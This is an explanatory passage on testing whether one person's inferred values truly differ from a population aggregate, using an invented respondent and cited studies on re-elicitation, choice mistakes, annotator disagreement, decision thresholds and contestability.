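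Asking Mara and the others in both settings would show whether she really differs from them. Suppose the others choose the patient with dependents 70% of the time at home and 55% at the clinic. If Mara's rates are about the same, she responds to each setting as they do, and her original gap came from comparing her clinic answers with their home answers. If she chooses that patient 68% of the time at home but 40% at the clinic, her gap is −0.09 at home and −0.61 at the clinic, so being at the clinic affects her more than it affects them. If this result holds up with enough answers, the difference is real but appears only at the clinic.

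The right figure depends on where the decision will apply. In the earlier example of someone who puts safety above freedom only during a pandemic, both priorities are genuine, but the pandemic answers would be a poor guide to policy in ordinary times. For the same reason, software that advises Mara at the clinic should give more weight to the answers she gave there, while a consultation on a national rule for allocating kidneys should ask everyone under the same conditions.

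A gap that disappears on matched questions, or once everyone uses the same definition, was never a difference in values. If Mara gives unusual weight to a value the list omitted, the difference is real but the analyst has attributed it to the wrong value. A gap is harder to classify when circumstances may have distorted her answers, for example if she was exhausted or a relative was watching. It is partly up to her whether those answers express her values.

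## Returning to the person with the estimate

The analyst can show Mara, the invented respondent, her answers, ask for her reasons and let her revise them, to find out whether she stands by them. This is re-elicitation, as repeating a question is, except that she now knows what she answered before. She can point out errors she makes every time, such as misreading a word. But she may also defend a slip, or the analyst's question may make her doubt an answer she meant and change it.

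### Choices and reasons in a Dutch consultation

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) examines what to do when people's choices suggest one set of values and their reasons another. It uses the Dutch energy consultation described earlier, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, including leaving energy to the market and letting residents organise it themselves. Participants could explain each policy they supported, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. Four annotators marked the values in these texts, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

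To infer values from the points, software needs a table of which values are relevant to each policy. The researchers began with one table for everyone, which counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations linked the two. A value's score is the total points a person gave to the policies it is relevant to. In the paper's example, someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six, so it scores 100. Cooperation is relevant to the first three and the last, so it scores 80. Nature scores 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

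A conflict arises when this ranking puts one value above another, but the person's explanations mention only the lower one. Suppose this person mentions only cooperation when explaining the 30 points they gave the third policy. The researchers give the explanation priority and conclude that cost-effectiveness was not relevant to that policy. The score for cost-effectiveness falls to 70, which puts cooperation first. The researchers compared this method, "reasons over choices" in the table, with four others.

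| Method | How it ranks a person's values |
|---|---|
| Choices only | By the points given to the policies each value is relevant to |
| Reasons only | By how many of the person's explanations mention each value |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | By choices, but if two values tie and the explanations mention only one, that one goes first |
| Reasons over choices | By choices, after correcting the table wherever an unmentioned value outranks a mentioned one |
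| Reasons compared across policies | By choices, after correcting the table wherever the explanations for two policies conflict |

The researchers also tried a combination of the last three methods. To judge the results, two evaluators read participants' points and explanations and decided which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators made 1,047 judgments, and 766 remained after the researchers dropped every "I do not know". On the 122 comparisons where both evaluators gave the same answer, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Using only the reasons worked nearly as well as the combination, so the points added little to what people had written. Comparing reasons across policies did slightly worse than choices alone.

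This is weaker evidence for trusting reasons than the figure of 2.64 suggests. The evaluators had read the explanations, and reading them favoured the methods that follow explanations. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, and the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged. Estimates from choices alone were also easy to beat, because the table made cost-effectiveness relevant to every policy. Cost-effectiveness therefore came first or tied for first for everyone, however they divided their points. A more detailed table might have made the choices more informative.

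### Asking people to settle the conflict

Some conflicts arise because a language model misinterprets a person's explanation, and others because the person's choices and reasons really differ. Liscio and colleagues propose a "disambiguation strategy" of asking the people whose two rankings are furthest apart. Each person confirms or corrects the values the model found in their explanations. The corrections also train the model to interpret other people's explanations.

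The researchers tested the strategy in a simulation, using the annotators' labels in place of participants' replies. The model started with labelled explanations from 10% of the participants and received those of another 39 people at each step. The researchers compared choosing people by their conflicts with choosing people at random and with choosing the explanations the model was least sure about. All three approaches improved the model and the value estimates at about the same rate, so choosing people by their conflicts had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. With about 30% of the explanations, each approach came close to the result of training on all of them.

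The distance measure may be part of the problem. Five values make ten pairs. A pair that the two rankings put in opposite orders adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that is tied in only one ranking adds 1. If a person's explanations mention none of the five values, all ten pairs are tied in the ranking by reasons, and the distance from a choice ranking without ties is 10. Someone whose reasons contradict their choices on four pairs scores only 8. Liscio and colleagues noticed that the strategy tended to select people who had written little. Those people have the least text to correct, so it would make more sense to ask them for reasons than to ask them to check the software's interpretation.

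The average distance between people's two rankings was also 8. The researchers calculated this distance from the annotators' labels, so the language model's mistakes cannot explain it. Ties, the shared table and real inconsistencies could all have contributed.

### Should reasons outrank choices?

To justify giving priority to reasons, Liscio and colleagues cite the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". Valuing privacy, for example, partly means treating effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. So if a value influenced a deliberate choice, it should appear in the person's explanation.

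The argument works better for values people mention than for values they leave out. Someone who mentions cooperation probably cares about it, but someone who doesn't mention cost may think it too obvious to write down. Yet the correction in the example depends on the omission, because it treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant.

Another objection is that stated reasons can be rationalisations. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation. If he is right, Mara may decide by intuition and then look for a respectable reason. The researchers respond that they are trying to support public participation through deliberation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a fair answer for a consultation, where citizens need reasons they can discuss, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants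 to know why Mara chose as she did.

The analyst can test a reason by what it predicts, rather than ranking reasons above or below choices. Suppose Mara says she favoured the patients with more years to gain because they were younger. The analyst writes 20 new questions in which the patients differ in age but have the same number of dependents and the same years to gain. If she picks the younger patient in 16 of them, her explanation is credible, since random choices would produce 16 or more less than 1% of the time. If she picks the younger patient in only 10, age probably wasn't her reason. Like repeated questions, these should come days later and be mixed with others, so that she doesn't simply choose whatever fits her earlier explanation.

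### When people break a rule they accept

People sometimes accept a principle and then make choices that break it. Economists disagree about whether such choices are mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let the people who made the choices decide. They call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the principle and the choices imply.

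Their laboratory experiment used gambles with prizes of up to $30 and six principles of rational choice. One was transitivity, which came up earlier as a consistency test. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. The experiment had three stages:

- Participants said which rules they wanted to make choices on their behalf. Besides the six principles, the list contained the opposite of each one and six meaningless rules.
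- They chose between gambles that the researchers had designed to tempt them into breaking the principles.
- They saw where their choices conflicted with rules they had selected. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict as it was.

Participants selected the principles about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time, but those who had selected a principle broke it about as often as those who had not. When they saw a violation, they changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases and gave up the principle in 13%. In just over a third of cases they kept both the principle and the choices that broke it. Many violations were therefore mistakes by people's own standards, but an analyst who assumed everyone would want to correct them would be wrong about half the time.

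Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each principle separately. If people revise their choices because they value a principle, they should do so more often after breaking it than after breaking its opposite. Bayle and colleagues found this pattern only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their new online experiment on the latter, with 451 people, confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller.

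For the other four principles, they suggest that people may not recognise violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out. This is plausible for rules about combining gambles, but one of the four is the simple rule that a person who chooses A over B once should always choose A over B. This rule is the most relevant to Mara, who has given different answers to the same trade-off. The experiment offers no good evidence that people regard such changes as mistakes.

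People may also revise their choices because they think the researchers want them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", whether researchers explain the principles in the abstract or confront people directly. The opposite rules partly guard against this, because someone who only wanted to please would have selected them too. But in a shorter online study, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the principle. This may be because they had more mistakes to correct or because they were easier to influence.

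Logic does not determine how Mara should weigh dependents against extra years of life, so the analyst can confront her only with principles she has stated herself. If she says parents of young children should always come first, the analyst can fairly show her the questions in which she passed over such a parent, but it would be unfair to present the majority's priorities as a rule she has broken.

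### Annotators who judged their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people review their earlier judgments without anyone telling them which ones look wrong. Four annotators first judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 500 pairs of sentences. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.

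At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. The explanations had no names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

The annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations. By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. After the researchers removed these, each pair of sentences still had 1.5 labels on average. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from errors the annotators themselves recognised.

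Relying on the group's verdict would have given different results. One text stated that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an advertising insert, and annotators compared it with the sentence that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for the label, while two of the other three accepted it. A majority vote would have kept a label that the annotator no longer believed. In other cases, the majority rejected an explanation that its author still accepted.

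These labels are about language rather than values. Whether one sentence implies another often has a defensible answer that doesn't depend on who is asked, but there is no such standard for how much weight Mara should give dependents. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) describes a closer case, two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Xu and colleagues also conclude that annotators' explanations help interpret a disagreement but do not fully settle whether it is an error.

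### What a retraction reveals

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the sentence labels using measurement-error models that separate variation due to the sentences from variation due to the annotators. They report that the two rounds were two months apart.

How often people rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the sentences. In the fitted model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations. The rate is about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more inclined to reject them, and about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation less inclined.

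Frequent retractions could mean that a person labels carelessly or judges strictly. Another of Chew and colleagues' models, which covers everyone's judgments of everyone's explanations, points to strictness. Acceptance varied far more with who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log-odds) than with who had written the explanation (0.13). All these figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

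Labels on ambiguous sentences had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on these sentences. This suggests that some people read an ambiguous sentence differently from the group and still stand by their reading later. However, the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves, so its link with differing from the consensus is partly circular. Chew and colleagues call their results evidence toward real variation in interpretation, but not proof, because people who share a habit or training could produce a similar pattern.

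If some people retract more readily than others, the analyst needs to know how often Mara retracts answers that nobody finds unusual. Over four days, she favoured the patient with extra years in 48 of 80 questions. Suppose she changes her mind about 10% of the answers she reviews, whatever they are. If she reviews only those 48, about five of them switch, and her rate of choosing the patient with dependents rises from 40% to 46%. Her gap shrinks from −1.25 to −1.01, even though she doubts her unusual answers no more than her other ones.

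Reviewing all 80 answers limits the problem, because she also reverses about three of the 32 that agree with the majority, so her gap shrinks only to −1.17. More importantly, the analyst can compare how often she reverses each kind of answer. If she reverses 5 of the 48 unusual answers and 3 of the other 32, she is about equally doubtful of both kinds. If she reverses 20 of the 48 but still 3 of the 32, many of her unusual answers were probably mistakes by her own standards, unless the way the analyst asked made her think they needed changing.

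### How asking changes the answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people express their preferences so that their answers would fit the choice model that a learning program assumes. Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game and said which path they preferred. The researchers had taught everyone the same scoring system, in which each move subtracted one point, each coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

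People can apply this system in more than one way. Suppose one vehicle picks up a coin but wanders away from the destination, while another heads straight for the destination but doesn't reach it. The first path is better if only the points earned so far count, but the second is better if the quality of the decisions counts. The researchers tried to push people towards one of these two approaches.

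In one experiment, participants (39 to 43 per condition) saw either the points each path had earned or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told them to use these figures, but their choices moved significantly towards whichever figure they saw. Training people to apply one approach also worked, with ten people per condition. When people trained in one game made choices in another, only the training about points still had a significant effect.

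Rewording the question had smaller and less predictable effects. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and each condition had nine or ten people. In the version with random jumps, tunnels moved the vehicle to an unpredictable place.

| New question | Version of the game | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which path has better immediate outcomes? | Standard | More weight on points earned | Small but significant |
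| Which path reflects better decision-making? | Standard | More weight on good decisions | Not significant |
| Which path reflects better decision-making? | Random jumps | More weight on good decisions | Not significant |
| Which path do you prefer to start with? | Random jumps | More weight on the expected final result | Not significant, but a significant shift towards good decisions |

The sample was too small for the nonsignificant results to show that wording is harmless. The last row shows that a new question can change answers in a direction its author did not intend.

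Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these effects as useful, since a program learns more accurately when people answer in the way it assumes. But the same effects can mislead an analyst who is testing an estimate. Showing Mara her estimated value weights is much like displaying the points for each path. If her later answers fit the estimate better, she may be following the figures she saw, so the better fit does not confirm that the estimate was right.

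People's answers can also depend on what they think the questions are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who think their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have. If Mara learns that software will use her answers to allocate kidneys, she may start answering as she thinks a fair official should. Those answers may be the right ones for designing the software, but they are not a repeat of her first questionnaire.

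Showing her the group's view adds pressure to conform. The annotators in the sentence study saw other people's explanations alongside their own, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names to reduce group dynamics. But the study had no comparison group that reviewed only its own explanations. Some annotators may have changed their minds because another annotator's argument was better, some because they were outnumbered, and some because they read the sentences again.

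The same uncertainty would affect Mara. Suppose she learns that the typical person favours the patient with dependents 70% of the time, and her own rate then rises from 40% to 55%. Her gap shrinks from −1.25 to −0.65. She may have learned something from the comparison or just conformed to the group. We can't tell which from her new answers, and they no longer measure what she would have said without the comparison.

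### A safe order of steps

Mara cannot forget what the analyst has shown her, so the steps that reveal least should come first.

| Step | What Mara sees | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blind repeat | The same questions, mixed with others and without her earlier answers | How much her answers vary |
| Neutral request for reasons | A selection of her answers, both usual and unusual | Misread words, missing values and questions on which she has no view |
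| Her own inconsistencies | Answers that conflict with each other or with a reason she gave | Which of them she stands by |
| The group's view, last or never | The population aggregate, or other people's reasons | Whether she changes her mind after hearing from others |

A blind repeat has to come first because it only works while she doesn't know which answers interest the analyst. When asking for reasons, the analyst should use the same words for every answer, such as "What mattered to you in this choice?" Asking why she passed over a patient with children would suggest she had done something wrong. She should also be able to say she has no reason or no preference. If she says she never thought of elderly parents as dependents, the analyst can stop there, define "dependents" for everyone and ask again.

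When showing her an inconsistency, the analyst should let her change the answer, change the principle, change both or leave everything as it is, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The analyst should vary the order of these options so that none looks like the expected response. She should see the estimate and the answers it came from only after this. She can then object to the estimate, but her later answers will no longer be an independent test of it.

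The analyst should keep the original answers and record each revision separately, with the step that prompted it. Some days later, the analyst can ask new questions to test whether a revision lasts. Suppose that Mara sees her inconsistencies and decides that extra years should usually come first. She revises her answers until only 20 of the 80 favour the patient with dependents. Her gap grows to −1.95, which shows that reflection can also move a person further from the group. If she then favours the patient with dependents in 16 of 40 new questions, she is back at 40%. Her choices don't follow the principle she stated, and the analyst should report both the revised 25% and the later 40%.

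We don't need the group's view to estimate what Mara values now. Sharing it is appropriate in a public deliberation, where people are supposed to hear each other's arguments and may change their minds for good reasons. Even there, she should see other people's reasons before the percentages, because she can assess the reasons on their merits but can learn from the percentages only that she is in the minority.

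### Whom to ask first

These steps take time, and Liscio and colleagues warn that the extra effort may put people off taking part. An analyst who cannot interview everyone needs a rule for choosing. Since picking the largest conflicts did no better than picking at random, a more promising rule is to start where a mistake is both likely and costly:

priority = chance that the current estimate leads to the wrong treatment × harm if it does

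Suppose a system treats a person as different from the group whenever their gap probably exceeds 0.5. On the earlier figures, the system has a 45% chance of being wrong to treat Mara as different after one session, and a 6% chance after four. If two people have these probabilities and a mistake would harm them equally, the analyst should ask the person at 45% first. If a mistake would do ten times as much harm to the person at 6%, that person's priority (probability times harm) is 0.60 against 0.45, so the analyst should ask them first instead.

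The 6% doesn't account for context mismatch or choice-model bias, so the analyst should move a person up the list if their reasons contradict their choices. A contradiction counts only if the reasons imply the opposite ranking of two values from the one the choices imply. The analyst should list people who gave few or no reasons separately, and need only briefly ask them for reasons.

Some interviews should go to people chosen at random, including those whose estimates are close to the population aggregate. An analyst with time for 50 interviews might choose ten of the respondents this way. Interviewing only people with unusual estimates would miss dissenters whose estimates look typical because of an error. The random interviews also show how often ordinary respondents retract ordinary answers, which the analyst needs to know before interpreting Mara's retractions.

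## Deciding whether the difference is real, and what to do with it

After these checks, the analyst has the results of several tests, the person's own comments, and a probability from the repeated sessions. The analyst still has to decide whether the difference is real, because the system will treat the person as typical or different even if nobody decides.

### Five verdicts

In the table, "estimation error" covers sampling error, occasion variation and choice-model bias.

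| Verdict | Pattern of evidence | Single result that overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The gap nearly vanishes in new answers from other days, or under a choice model that predicts those answers better | The gap returns at its old size in a larger set of answers, under the better model |
| Context mismatch | The gap nearly vanishes when everyone gets the same questions, definitions and circumstances | The gap persists when another matched set removes a flaw in the first |
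| Unsettled preference | Answers vary between days much more than other people's, and the person often abstains when allowed to | Answers to the same questions become stable and stay so for several sessions |
| Real difference | The gap persists across days, on matched questions and under every plausible choice model, and the person stands by it | Correcting one misread word or adding one missing consideration removes the gap |
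| Unresolved | The tests conflict, or there are too few answers for them to detect a problem | A new test gives a result that only one of the remaining explanations predicts |

Concluding that a difference is real takes the most evidence because it requires ruling out every other explanation. A retraction in an interview isn't enough to overturn that conclusion unless the person's new answers support the retraction.

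A gap can also be partly estimation error and partly real. If it shrinks from −1.25 to −0.70 on matched questions and then stays there, context mismatch explains about 0.55 of it, and the remaining 0.70 may be real.

### Combining the evidence for Mara

Suppose Mara, the invented respondent, chose the patient with dependents in 32 of 80 questions over four days. Her gap stayed near −1.20 on matched questions, and she retracted her unusual answers no more often than her ordinary ones. The four sessions gave a 0.94 chance that her gap exceeds 0.5, provided that the choice model fits her and that she and the group answered the same question. To allow for the possibility that one of these conditions fails, the analyst calculates:

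overall probability = c × 0.94 + (1 − c) × q

Here c is the analyst's confidence that the model and context are sound, and q is the chance of a real difference larger than 0.5 if they are not. If c is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the overall probability of such a difference is 0.752 + 0.06, or about 0.81.

The 0.8 and the 0.3 are judgments, though the analyst can give reasons for them. If the model or context is unsound, Mara's answers reveal little about her values, so the best guide is how common such gaps are. With a population standard deviation of 0.6, about 40% of people have a gap larger than 0.5 in either direction, and about 20% have one in Mara's direction. A q of 0.3 is between those two figures.

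Passing a test should raise c more when the test was more likely to detect a fault. Suppose the only fault worth worrying about is the side bias from the earlier example, and a check on 80 answers misses it 45% of the time and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. An analyst who was 65% confident before Mara passed the check should be about 80% confident afterwards.

The next table shows how the overall probability depends on both judgments.

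| Confidence in the model and context | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Confidence in the model and context matters most. Even if more answers to the same questions raised the 0.94 to 1, the overall probability would only reach 0.86, so the analyst would do better to look for faults in the model. The same 80 answers produced the 0.94 and passed the side-bias check, so the analyst should not count the two results as independent evidence.

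Even if Mara really does differ from the group, we still don't know which patient she favours. After shrinkage, her estimated gap is −0.95, which puts her rate of choosing the patient with dependents at about 47%. Even if the model and context are sound, there is only about a 64% chance that she favours the extra years. Software that has to choose one patient on her behalf should use that 64% rather than the 94%.

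### How costs set the threshold

Let p be the probability of a real difference, H the harm of overriding one, and E the harm of acting on an error. Treating the person as typical has an expected harm of p × H, and treating them as different has an expected harm of (1 − p) × E. Treating them as different is therefore better when:

p > E / (E + H)

If overriding a real difference is three times as bad as acting on an error, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The threshold is 0.75 if acting on an error is three times as bad as overriding a real difference.

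Mara's probability of 0.81 after four sessions passes both thresholds. After one session, it was 0.55 if the model and context were sound, or 0.50 overall using the same judgments about them. That passes only the lower threshold, so two systems with the same evidence but different thresholds could justifiably treat her differently. After four sessions, she would still miss the higher threshold of 0.75 if the analyst's confidence in the model and context fell below about 70%.

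The analyst can also investigate further before deciding. An investigation that would settle the question is worth doing if its burden is smaller than the expected harm of the better immediate choice. The less serious of the two mistakes counts as one unit of harm. At a 0.81 probability that Mara's difference is real, the better immediate choice is to treat her as different. The expected harm of that choice is 0.19 units if overriding her is the worse mistake and 0.56 units if acting on an error is worse. The second case therefore justifies about three times as much investigation.

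The analyst has to judge how bad each kind of error is, because no calculation can settle that. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* argues that people who build models "always take part in the contest" over values, and that formal models concentrate power in their hands. An analyst who treats one error as three times as bad as the other has taken a position on how much dissent matters. They should fix this ratio before seeing who falls on which side, and publish it.

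### A personal assistant and a public rule

Suppose a personal assistant drafts Mara's reply to a public consultation on kidney allocation. If it overrides a real difference, it submits the majority's opinion under her name. If it acts on an estimation error, it drafts an opinion she doesn't hold, but she can correct the draft before it goes out, so a threshold of 0.25 is reasonable. If the assistant sent replies without showing her, both mistakes would put a false opinion in her name, and a threshold near 0.5 would be more appropriate.

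Patients bear the consequences of a public kidney allocation rule, and no one proposes basing it on Mara's values alone. If the rule uses the median of thousands of respondents, her estimate barely changes it, so the authority can count her answers without deciding whether her difference is real. That decision matters when one person has unusual influence, as under an egalitarian aggregate, which a single distant estimate can change substantially. An error would then affect every patient on the list, which is a good reason for a threshold of 0.75.

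People who gave few answers, or whose comments the software interprets poorly, will rarely reach a high threshold such as 0.75, even if they really differ. An authority that uses such a threshold should therefore collect more answers from these people before treating them as typical.

### Deferring to the person

Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge what is good for people who sometimes choose badly. Its main argument for deferring to the person is that an outsider can seldom prove a choice mistaken. The economist Douglas Bernheim argues that we shouldn't ignore a choice just because it is odd. He classifies a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood what the information available to them showed about the options, and would choose differently if they understood it.

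In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. The red box contains apples. Her misunderstanding doesn't prove that she chose wrongly, because she may prefer pears to apples. The choice was a mistake if she takes the red box after looking inside both. By the same test, an analyst needs to show both that Mara misread "dependents" and that she answers differently once she knows the definition.

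Bernheim also considers Norman, who never orders salad. An economist claims that Norman really prefers salad but always acts out of habit. If Norman would not choose salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to believe in the hidden preference. Likewise, an analyst who thinks that Mara "really" agrees with the majority should be able to name conditions under which she would give the majority's answer.

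In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard. They argue that wrongly discounting a sound choice is worse than missing a faulty one, and that overruling people requires a high standard of proof. They also doubt that evidence could ever prove someone's goals wrong. For example, claims that people put "too little weight" on health when they buy sugary drinks usually turn out to be claims that people overlook or misunderstand the risks.

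Bernheim and colleagues tested three ways of detecting faulty choices. People chose between gambles, and between similar-looking riskless options, one of which paid more. The most direct method was to have people fill in a table of what each option would pay. In the riskless tasks, this method missed about 25% of the wrong choices and flagged about 17% of the right ones. Wrong choices were fairly rare, so only about 35% of the flagged choices were wrong. A misunderstanding makes an answer unreliable, but it doesn't show that the opposite answer is right.

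Another method treats low confidence as a sign of error, but people often reported low confidence because they could not know how a gamble would turn out or because they found the options almost equally good. The remaining method attributes a pattern of choices to error if the same pattern appears in tasks where it is clearly wrong. Here those tasks involved no risk, and much of the match arose because people mistook them for risky ones. The match weakened when the researchers reminded people that there was no risk. These experiments concerned small sums of money, but they are a good reason not to discount Mara's answers merely because she feels unsure about them.

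Brain data are unlikely to settle the matter either. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) points out that activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in valuing options, depends on context and so doesn't directly measure welfare.

The case for deference is limited because it rests on Bernheim's premise that people are the best judges of their own well-being, and Mara's answers concern other people's lives. The premise supports taking her word about what she values, but it doesn't give her values special authority over who receives a kidney.

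### Deferring to the population when data are thin

The opposite position is that the population's values are the safer guide until a person has given enough answers. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) compares a mandate, which gives everyone the same option, with letting people who make errors choose for themselves. Suppose A is better for 70% of people, B is better for the other 30%, and every mistake does equal harm. Mandating A is right for 70% of people, so free choice does better only if people choose correctly more than 70% of the time.

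The same arithmetic applies to software that infers values. Acting on individual estimates beats acting on the aggregate only if the estimates pick the right option for more than 70% of people. With five answers per person they may not, and then using the aggregate would serve people better on average. But the paper also finds that the best set of options to leave open doesn't always grow as people become more rational, so reliability alone doesn't determine how much freedom to give them.

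An average benefit is also a weak reason to override a particular person whom the analyst has already checked. When data are thin, shrinkage works better than a rule that ignores the person until they have given enough answers, because it gives their views more weight gradually as they answer more questions.

The analyst's own preferences may also affect the decision. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models an outsider who can let a person choose between two options or impose one of them. Some outsiders are more inclined to intervene when the person might make a mistake. Others may prefer that the person choose without information, because the resulting mistakes favour the option these outsiders want. An analyst who shares the majority's priorities could similarly be content with limited data, because it leaves the majority's values in place.

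### Leaving the case open

A system can also act on what is clear and leave the rest undecided. Bernheim proposes setting aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, then counting one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone would accept for an object ranges from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, Bernheim would report that range. He thinks people often construct a judgment only when they need one, so a single true value may not exist.

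Mara has answered the same trade-off both ways, so by this rule she does not clearly favor either patient. The analyst could ask new questions to find out how far the ambiguity extends. Suppose she always chooses the patient with dependents when the other would gain up to two extra years, and never does when the other would gain nine or more. The analyst could then report that her view is clear in those cases and unsettled in between.

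Requiring a strict "never" works better for large disagreements than for small ones, because one slip would make a clear preference look ambiguous. Allowing a small rate of slips would solve this, but the analyst would then need a choice model again.

The system still has to act while a case is open. If it uses the aggregate during that time, it has in practice deferred to the population. The analyst should say what the system will do in the interim, favour actions that are easy to reverse, and set a date for review. Liscio and colleagues note that value inference needs a criterion for when its results are good enough to use, and that finding one is an unsolved research problem.

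By default, the estimate of a person's values that their answers support should be kept, with its uncertainty reported accurately, and replaced only if there is evidence of a specific fault. When estimates are used to set a rule that affects other people, anyone who wants to give one of them unusual influence should have to show that it is sound.

### Consent and dissent

Even a careful verdict may be wrong, so the person needs a way to challenge it. Liscio and colleagues argue that value inference is legitimate only if people consent to it and have explicit ways to dispute the results. They also suggest that software could use inferred values to check whether an action someone has agreed to fits that person's values. This could catch careless consent, but it would be circular if the person is disputing the estimate itself. If the software has wrongly inferred that Mara puts dependents first,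 it will rate a rule favouring them as a good fit for her.

*From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes contestable AI systems as open and responsive to human dispute and intervention throughout their lifecycle. Mara should therefore be able to object to the list of values and the wording of the questions, as well as the final verdict. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examines public submissions on a proposed set of AI ethics principles. Some submitters valued contestability in itself, while others valued it as a way to support accountability and fairness or to find systems that don't work properly.

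An analyst who invites objections only to find faults could stop answering them once they rarely reveal any. But if being able to contest an estimate is valuable in itself, Mara deserves a reasoned reply even when her objection is mistaken. Replying takes little effort, so a system can satisfy both views. Objections are still a poor substitute for checking the estimates, because people can't dispute an estimate they have never seen.

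### How checking only unusual people creates agreement

Suppose an analyst rechecks only the people whose estimates are far from the aggregate. In the earlier population of 1,000 invented people, 50 truly differed. The 5% test flagged 30 of them and 48 people who matched the aggregate. The remaining 92.2% of the population looked typical, including the 20 people who differed but weren't flagged.

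| Procedure | People counted as different | Apparent agreement with the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| No recheck | 78 | 92.2% |
| Coin flip for each flagged person | 39 | 96.1% |
| Perfect recheck of flagged people only | 30 | 97.0% |
| Perfect recheck of everyone | 50 | 95.0% |

The coin flip contains no information about anyone's values, yet it raises apparent agreement by almost four percentage points and reclassifies half of the 30 real dissenters as typical. A recheck that covers only flagged people can only move them towards the aggregate. Even a perfect one overstates agreement, because it removes the false dissenters but misses the 20 hidden ones.

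Medical laboratories have the same problem. In discrepant analysis, a laboratory compares a new test with an existing one and runs a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix on the problems with the practice.

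One-sided checking can also make later errors more likely. If the analyst uses the corrected estimates to measure how much people differ, the result will be too small, and shrinkage will pull the next unusual person's estimate harder towards the centre.

The remedy is to give the same checks to a random sample of people who look typical. If the analyst checks 100 of the 922 unflagged people, about two should differ from the group, which suggests about 20 among all 922. This estimate is rough, since finding two in 100 is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 2 to 65. But it would still show that some unflagged people differ, which the analyst could not learn by checking only flagged people.

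Typical people need the same number of new questions, the same definitions and the same requests for reasons as unusual ones. Interviewers should not know whether a person was classed as typical or unusual. The analyst should also apply the same standard for changing an estimate to both, because imperfect checks will make some typical people look different and some dissenters look typical.

### What to record and what to change

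Besides the original answers and each revision, the analyst should record:

- the date, circumstances and exact wording of each question
- the choice models and assumed populations, including those that gave a different result
- the judgments behind the probability, such as the 0.8 and the 0.3 for Mara
- the costs, the threshold and who chose them
- the verdict, and the result that would overturn it

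Each verdict calls for a different change to the person's estimate and to the aggregate.

| Verdict | The person's estimate | The population aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Re-estimate from new answers or a better model | Recalculate, after looking for the same fault in other people's estimates |
| Context mismatch | Keep the answers, labelled with the context they apply to | Use only comparable answers, and correct faulty questions for everyone |
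| Unsettled preference | Report a range or an abstention | Count the abstention separately, not as support for the majority |
| Real difference | Keep it, with its uncertainty | Include it at full weight, and look for others who share it |
| Unresolved | Keep it with a wide range and a review date | Calculate the aggregate with and without it |

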